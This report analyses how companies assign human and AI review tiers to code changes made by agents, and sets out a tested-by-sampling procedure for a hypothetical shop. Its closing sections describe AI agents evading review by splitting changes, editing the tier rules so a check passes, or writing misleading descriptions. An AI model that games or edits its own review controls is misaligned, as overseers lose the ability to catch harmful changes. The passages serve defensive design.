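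Even Meta's sample is too small to show that catastrophes are rare. If none of the 331,720 changes RADAR released had caused one, Meta could be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, only that the true rate was below three in 331,720, or about one in 110,000. At its peak, RADAR would release 110,000 changes in about a week if it released 62% of those it reviewed. A perfect record would therefore still be compatible with about one catastrophe a week at that pace. Such a rate is very unlikely for other reasons, including that most of the changes are harmless, but the record alone can't exclude it.

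A history of careful review can mislead the model as well. In Meta's data, changes with more reviewers caused *more* severe incidents. Mockus and colleagues suggest that engineers already add reviewers to changes that worry them, and that some of those changes fail anyway. They avoid deploying any model that would seem to encourage fewer reviews. The shop could have the opposite problem in payments. If two careful people have always checked every change there, payments will have few past incidents and its changes will get low scores. If the shop then stops the checks because of those scores, it removes the protection that kept incidents rare.

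### Some consequence is built in

Meta trained its model on severe incidents rather than on every bug. A fault counts as a severe incident only if it disables a core function with no workaround, brings in many critical complaints from customers, or causes an important problem in an area such as privacy, security or billing. A misaligned button would not count. A model trained on such incidents learns to find changes that cause serious harm, which is a considerable improvement on the ownership studies, where every defect counted equally.

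The strongest predictor in Meta's regression was whether an earlier change to one of the same files had caused a severe incident, followed by whether the file belonged to a core service. A change to code that many people depend on will therefore tend to score higher than the same change elsewhere.

The reply is right that a high score from Meta's model indicates some consequence as well as likelihood, but a low score is not good evidence that a change would do little harm. The weight for a core service reflects how often changes to such services cause severe incidents, not how much harm those incidents do. In the shop's formula, doubling the weight for a critical service would raise the currency edit's score from 0.25% to 0.67%, still far below 23%.

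The shop could instead weight each past incident by what it cost. A single €5 million incident would then count as much as 5,000 incidents of €1,000, and the model would mostly learn to recognise that one change. The shop could also predict severity separately. *Learning from Change* cites earlier work in which XGBoost predicted the severity of IT incidents well. This would work best for common kinds of incident, because a severity model would also have few examples of the worst ones to learn from.

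The feature for critical services comes closest to measuring consequence. Meta had already classified its most important services by how critical they are, much as the shop's managers did when they gave payments a 4, so the model didn't have to learn which services were critical.

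## Assigning review tiers and checking them

The shop now has a loss level for each service, a graph of what a change can reach, ownership records and perhaps a risk score. It must use these to assign each change a *review tier*, the amount and kind of review that policy requires. In 2026, several companies described how they assign tiers. Their rules are hard to compare at first because a tier determines how many people must approve a change at one company, but only how much an AI reviewer reads at another.

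### Tiers based on size

At Cloudflare, AI agents review changes that the company's own engineers propose. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives a simplified version of the rule that sets the tier. A program counts the files in a change and the lines it adds and removes, then uses the first line of this list that fits:

1. More than 50 files, or any file with a path that sounds related to security: full.
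2. At most 10 lines and at most 20 files: trivial.
3. At most 100 lines and at most 20 files: lite.
4. Anything else: full.

A trivial change gets two agents: a coordinator and one general reviewer. A lite change gets four, and a full review uses at least seven, including specialists in security and performance. The average review costs $0.20 for a trivial change, $0.67 for a lite change and $1.68 for a full review.

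The tier doesn't determine how many people read the change. Cloudflare writes that its system doesn't replace human review, at least with current models. The coordinator can approve a change or block it from merging, but it bases that decision on the faults the agents find.

Size is a sensible basis for this purpose because a longer change gives the agents more to read, but it can badly underrate a *migration*, a script that changes a database's structure. Suppose a ten-line migration in `db/migrate/` deletes a column of delivery instructions from the shop's orders. The change is in one file whose path has nothing to do with security, so the rule classes it as trivial. Cloudflare hides most machine-generated files from the agents but not migrations, so the agents would see the deletion. However, only two agents would review it, and Cloudflare gives the coordinator a cheaper model for trivial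 changes.

Giving trivial changes a lighter review saves little money. Cloudflare ran 24,529 trivial reviews in 30 days. At average prices, giving all of them a full review would have added about $36,000, though the real increase would be lower because small changes take less reading. Moving only the migrations to the full tier would cost a fraction of that.

### Tiers based on a model's judgement

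Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a language model estimate the risk of each change. According to Help Net Security's *Cursor Automations turns code review and ops into background tasks* (2026), the estimate accounts for blast radius, technical complexity and effect on infrastructure. The system approves low-risk changes automatically and finds reviewers for the rest among people who have worked on the code. In *Agentic codeowners* (2026), Zakariasson explains the motive by comparing a safe refactor of 50 files with three dangerous lines, which is nearly the same comparison that GitLab uses.

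The instructions in Cursor's *Assign PR reviewers* list examples for each class. Changes to shared internal libraries are medium-high, and changes to login or the security model are high. Migrations that affect live data are also high, unless they meet a separate definition of low-risk migrations. The deleted column would probably rate high, but a model has to decide whether the exception applies. Stengg and colleagues found that such decisions can vary from one run to the next.

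The team behind Anthropic's Claude Code uses a model to decide how many people must approve a change. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. A *classifier*, here a model that sorts changes into categories, reads each change and sets its tier. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post, lists the tiers:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
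|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still flag a change for human review when its tier requires none, and changes to some paths always need it. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, possibly the author, without increasing reverts or incidents.

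Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out that nobody has checked these figures independently. They also don't show that the number of bad changes fell. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes. A revert rate also counts a misspelled menu item the same as a leak of customers' code.

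@IT also reports that the team has no mechanism to tighten approval automatically when reverts or incidents rise. The engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

When Anthropic first offered its AI reviewer to customers, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". In November 2026 Anthropic launched a test version of a tool that can approve changes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, customers write a policy that sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. If several rules match a change, the strictest applies.

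GitLab plans to go less far at first. Its risk levels, from low to critical, will only inform reviewers, because GitLab wants people to find the levels trustworthy before anything depends on them. The plan has a useful rule for sensitive subjects, which it calls *domain gates*. A change to login code, a database migration or deployment settings can't rate below high, and a change to payments or cryptography can't rate below critical. The final level is

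final level = max(level from the weighted signals, minimum for the subject)

So a migration's level stays at high or above, however safe the other signals make it look. Other vendors also exclude some code from a model's discretion. For example, customers of Augment Code's *Risk Analyzer* list the paths that a person must always review.

### Amazon and the seniority of the author

Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in early March 2026. The Financial Times obtained an internal email and a briefing that mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. Junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, according to *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report.

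Amazon disputes this. The company told Fortune that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it doesn't require such approval (Rogelberg 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). The incident involving AI was the one that began with an outdated wiki. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* accepts that account of the cause but still says Amazon introduced the extra senior reviews, so it isn't clear what rule, if any, Amazon's engineers had to follow.

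A rule like the reported one uses the author's seniority to judge how likely a change is to contain a mistake. This is partly reasonable, since a junior engineer may not recognise a mistake in code that an agent wrote, but it does not account for the consequence of a mistake. A junior engineer's AI-assisted correction to a help page would need a senior engineer's review, while a senior engineer could follow the ordinary rules when changing how the site charges customers. If agents write nearly all the code, the rule also stops separating changes by AI use and depends only on job title.

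Amazon's next measure came closer to using a loss level. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 Tier-1 systems, which directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it, whether a person or an AI tool had written the code.

The reported losses support the switch. The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* puts the outage linked to Amazon's AI assistant at nearly 120,000 lost orders. Another outage, on 5 March, reportedly lost about 6.3 million. Internal documents suggested that it came from a change deployed without the formal approval process. A rule about AI assistance would probably have missed that change, while a rule about critical systems would have covered it, but only if the company also prevented people from bypassing the process.

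| Scheme | Basis for the tier | What the tier decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Lines, files, security-sounding paths | How many AI agents read the change |
| Cursor | A model's estimate of risk | Automatic approval or a human reviewer |
| Claude Code team | A model's reading of the change, plus fixed paths | Zero, one or two human approvals |
| GitLab (planned) | Weighted signals, with a minimum for some subjects | Nothing yet; reviewers see the level |
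| Amazon, as first reported and disputed | AI assistance and the author's seniority | Whether a senior engineer must approve |
| Amazon's 90-day reset | Whether the system is Tier 1 | Two reviews and documentation |

### A procedure for the shop

The shop could combine its own signals using the procedure below. The procedure is based on the evidence for each signal, but it is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

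1. Start from the highest loss level among the modified service and everything the change can reach, including links through settings, database tables and messages.
2. Lower the level to 1 if a program can show that the change belongs to a harmless type. An edited comment qualifies if every assembled program stays identical.
3. Lower level 2 or 3 by one if the change will go through a staged release and a fault would show up in the early stages. Leave level 4 alone.
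4. Raise the level to 4 if the change would do something that nobody can undo, such as deleting data.
5. Raise it by one if the affected code has no current owner.
6. Raise it by one if the risk score is above a threshold. A low score changes nothing.

The result, which can't exceed 4, is the review tier:

| Tier | Review before release |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tests and an AI reviewer; people read a random sample afterwards |
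| 2 | One developer who neither wrote the change nor instructed the agent |
| 3 | Close reading by an owner of the most critical service affected |
| 4 | Close reading by two people, including an owner of each level 4 service affected, and a written plan for repairing any harm |

The steps that lower the level come first so that they can't cancel a reason for raising it. Lowering also requires stronger evidence, because wrongly lowering the level of a change to payments could lose the shop €5 million, while wrongly raising it wastes an hour of reading.

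Parts of the procedure have precedents. GitLab's domain gates also set a minimum that other signals can't reduce, and Meta's RADAR refuses some code regardless of its risk score. But the size of each adjustment is a guess. An unowned service might need two extra levels, or none if someone can learn the code in an afternoon.

The obvious objection is that ignoring low scores wastes attention, since most changes to payments are correct. That is true, and the waste can be estimated. Suppose the shop's 200 daily changes fall into the tiers like this:

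| Tier | Changes a day | Reading time per change | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 minutes | 8.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 minutes | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 2 × 30 minutes | 30 |

The total is about 48 hours, or 2.4 hours per developer, compared with five hours each for reading everything. That is still a lot, and most of it goes to Tier 4, so the shop would save more time by keeping customers' addresses out of services that don't need them than by having reviewers work faster.

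### Six changes under both rules

Here are six changes the shop might see in one morning, with the tier each would get from Cloudflare's published rule and from the procedure. The comparison is a little unfair to Cloudflare, which uses its rule only to allocate AI agents, but a shop could easily copy the same thresholds to decide which changes need a human reviewer.

| Change | Size rule | Procedure | Deciding fact |
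|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines of landing-page wording | Trivial | 1 | No code changes |
| 400-line dashboard refactor | Full | 1 | Nothing important depends on the dashboard |
| Three lines on login-token lifetime | Trivial, or full if the path sounds like security | 4 | Accounts is level 4 |
| One line of rounding in `money` | Trivial | 4 | Reaches payments |
| Ten-line migration dropping an orders column | Trivial | 4 | Rollback can't restore the data |
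| One configuration value for the storefront | Trivial | 3 | Settings skip the staged release |

The landing page belongs to the storefront, which is level 3. A program can confirm that the change edits only displayed text, so the procedure lowers the change to level 1. This exemption needs a limit, because a sentence that promises free delivery can cost the shop money even when no code changes. The shop could restrict the exemption to text that contains no numbers, prices or terms of sale, and have a person read the rest.

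The dashboard refactor starts at level 1 only if the shop has safeguarded the purchasing script, for example by requiring a member of staff to confirm every order it places. Without that safeguard, a wrong total could cause the script to order 10,000 refrigerators, and the change would belong in tier 4 because the shop can't reverse the order.

A login token is a code that a customer's browser sends to show that she has already logged in. Suppose an agent means to make tokens last 30 minutes but makes them last 30 days. The software keeps running and customers can still place orders. A month later, someone at a library computer opens the previous visitor's account. Staged release wouldn't reveal this fault, and Cloudflare's rule would require a full review only if the file had a suitable name, such as `auth/token.py`. The same change in `accounts/settings.py` might not get one.

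The invented risk formula gives the refactor 1.8% and the token change only 0.4%, which is why the procedure ignores low scores.

The rounding change is the hardest of the six to recognise from its text. GitLab's minimum levels would catch the token change and the migration, but a function that rounds numbers needn't mention billing, so the shop has to know that payments uses it. The library also has no real owner, which would raise the tier if it weren't already 4.

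The migration starts at level 3 if the orders table belongs to checkout, then rises to 4 because the column's contents would be lost. Migration tools often generate a reverse script, but it only creates an empty column. A reviewer can make the change much safer by asking for two steps: first stop every program from using the column, then save a copy of its data and delete the column a month later.

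The configuration value is the number of seconds the storefront waits for search before showing the page without search results. An engineer raises it from 2 to 20. If search hangs, requests pile up and the storefront stops responding, which is a level 3 loss. The change could drop to tier 2 if the setting went through a staged release and someone tested it with search hanging. But the shop sends settings to every server at once, so the change stays in tier 3.

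### Testing the tiers before relying on them

In *shadow running*, the shop assigns a tier to every change but still reviews them as before. Anthropic's tool has an observe mode that shows what the policy would decide without enforcing it. GitLab's informational levels would serve the same purpose.

After a month, the shop would have about 4,200 changes with tiers. It can see how much reading the policy would require, then look for tier 1 changes in which reviewers found a serious fault. The reviewers shouldn't know the tier, or they will skim the changes marked tier 1 and appear to confirm the marking. Changes they approved without comment are weak evidence of whether the tier was right.

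*Replaying past incidents* tests the rules on changes known to have caused harm. The shop takes the change behind each incident and works out its tier from the grades, graph and ownership records as they stood the day before. Using today's graph could make the rules look more effective than they were, because someone may have added a missing link because of the incident.

The Claude Code team does something similar with its AI reviewer. According to @IT, engineers collected changes that had caused incidents or needed reverting, confirmed the bug in each, and now run the reviewer on the collection every day. This tests whether the reviewer finds the bug. The shop also needs to test whether the change would have been sent to a person for review.

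A replay has few cases. If the procedure puts 11 of 12 past incidents in tier 3 or 4, the true share could plausibly be as low as 62%. The cases are also biased, since they include only faults that got past the old review. The shop should add dangerous changes that reviewers stopped, because these would go live if the new policy removed the reviewer. It should also replay some harmless changes, because a rule that put every change in tier 4 would catch all 12 incidents.

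Once the policy is in force, tier 1 changes no longer get a human reviewer, so nobody would notice if the rules were putting dangerous changes in that tier. In *sampled review*, a program picks five of the day's 100 tier 1 changes at random, and someone reads each for half an hour, as if it were in tier 3, for a total of 2.5 hours a day. The reader looks for faults and for changes that belonged in a higher tier. Misplaced changes are probably much more common than incidents, so the sample can reveal a bad rule before it does any damage.

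The sample reveals only the faults that its readers notice. The shop can test the readers by mixing in some old faulty changes, in a copy of the codebase so that nothing goes live. If they notice only 60% of these, finding no faults in the sample is weaker evidence that there are none.

Comparing the list of changes that went live with the list of changes that got a tier is also useful, because it shows which changes bypassed the policy. The change behind Amazon's largest outage reportedly did so.

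### What a clean record can show

Suppose 3,000 tier 1 changes go live without a human reviewer and none causes an incident. If the true rate were one incident per 1,000 changes, the chance of such a run would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller, so the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n changes without an incident, and it also gave the limit for RADAR's record. A single incident in the 3,000 changes would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

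The limit isn't an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. But if the shop makes 10,000 such changes a year, the record is still compatible with ten incidents a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the loss level:

- If each incident costs €1,000, ten cost €10,000. Reading all 10,000 changes for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, or €300,000 at €60 an hour. The record is good enough to leave these changes unread.
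- If each incident costs €5 million, ten cost €50 million. The same record is useless as a reason to stop reading.

For level 4 code, the shop might want to be confident of less than one incident in ten years, which is 1 in 100,000 changes at 10,000 changes a year. That would take 300,000 changes without an incident, or 30 years of work. Since the shop can't wait that long for a clean record to show that the code meets the target, the code would need some other protection, such as the check in payments that refuses an order when the totals disagree.

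The same arithmetic applies to the sample, which at five changes a day comes to 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. If none of them belonged in a higher tier, the share of misplaced changes is probably below 0.24%, or 60 of the year's 25,000 tier 1 changes. If the readers notice only 60% of misplaced changes, the limit rises to 0.4%, or 100 changes.

These limits also hold only if future changes resemble past ones and all incidents so far have been discovered. If the shop switches to a different agent or relaxes the conditions for tier 1, it should start counting again. A change that introduces a rounding error nobody discovers for six months will count as a success until then.

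### Tier inflation

Tiers can creep upwards, as loss levels can. The procedure has three ways to raise a tier, and nobody gets blamed for using them. After each incident, somebody will propose another way. If half of the shop's changes ended up in tier 4, two half-hour readings of each would take 100 hours a day, the same time as reading every change once.

About 60% of Cloudflare's reviews were full reviews, which shows how easily the top tier becomes the normal one. When software agents do the reviews, this costs only money, but human reviewers would run out of time.

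The shop can record why each change moved up and review the most common reasons every few months. If a rule has raised 500 changes and readers found nothing wrong in any of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the share of faulty changes. That may justify dropping the rule for level 2 services, though not for level 4.

Emergency overrides are another way to check the tiers. At Cloudflare, engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", and in one month they did this for 288 of 48,095 changes, or 0.6%. Zakariasson reports that Cursor requires a short reason for each override, so that the company can check what happened and adjust the system. A rising number of overrides would suggest that the tiers are too strict, or that people have learned that nobody reads the reasons.

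### Splitting a change to avoid review

If a rule assigns review tiers by change size, an agent can split a 400-line change into forty ten-line changes that each count as trivial. The agent doesn't have to intend to avoid review. It may have produced smaller changes because those merged faster in the past.

Splitting a change gains much less under the procedure, because changing one line in payments has the same loss level as changing 400. But splitting can still lower the risk score and hide what the parts do together. Suppose one change adds a function to payments' shared code that refunds an order without checking the original payment. Nothing calls the function yet, so its reach is empty. A week later, another change adds a button to the internal dashboard that calls it. A reviewer who sees only one of these changes might find nothing alarming.

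The shop could assign one tier to all the changes an agent makes for the same task, and recalculate reach when new code starts calling old code. It shouldn't discourage small changes as such, because they are easier to read and undo.

An author can also enlarge a change after it has received its tier. GitLab's planned assessment runs only once, when someone opens the change or marks it ready. If the author adds code later, the reviewer sees a note that the assessment is out of date. An outdated assessment is harmless while the level only informs people, but if the level controlled approval, an agent could open a change that only corrects a comment and add payments code afterwards. The shop should recalculate the tier whenever the code changes and cancel any approvals that don't meet the new tier's requirements.

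### Agents that edit the rules

The rules for assigning tiers are usually in a file in the same codebase, so an agent that can propose code changes can also propose changes to the rules. An agent tasked with getting a fix merged might add `payments/` to the list of harmless paths to make a failing check pass.

Cursor and Anthropic both prevent a change from relaxing its own review. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, if a change edits the review policy, Cursor's agent judges it by the previous version of the policy, and requires human review if it can't find that version. Anthropic's tool reads the policy from the main branch, the agreed current version of the code, not from the proposed change.

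Neither safeguard covers the case where one change relaxes the rules, perhaps as a "configuration clean-up", and a second passes under the relaxed rules once the first has merged. Changes to the rules therefore need the strictest review. Cursor's instructions partly meet this need by rating changes to `CODEOWNERS` as high risk.

The shop should treat the rule file as level 4, along with everything else that determines a tier: the loss levels, the list of harmless types, the links that the graph ignores, the risk threshold and the stages of a release. Keeping them all in a separate repository that agents can't write to is simpler still.

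If a language model sets the tier, an agent can also influence the tier through the description it writes, as with Meta's risk score. Cloudflare removes any tags in a description that could be mistaken for part of the system's own instructions, but this wouldn't stop a misleading description in plain English. The procedure takes the starting level from a table and a graph, so the description's wording can't lower it.

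Some gaps need no edit, because the policy already allows them. Anthropic's documentation lists several ways a change can merge when only its author has looked at it. If a policy requires one person, the author can be that person. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's may count. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't by itself start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. To test for such gaps, the shop can switch off the exemption for comments, have an agent propose a harmless edit to a comment in payments, and see whether the edit merges before two people have approved it.
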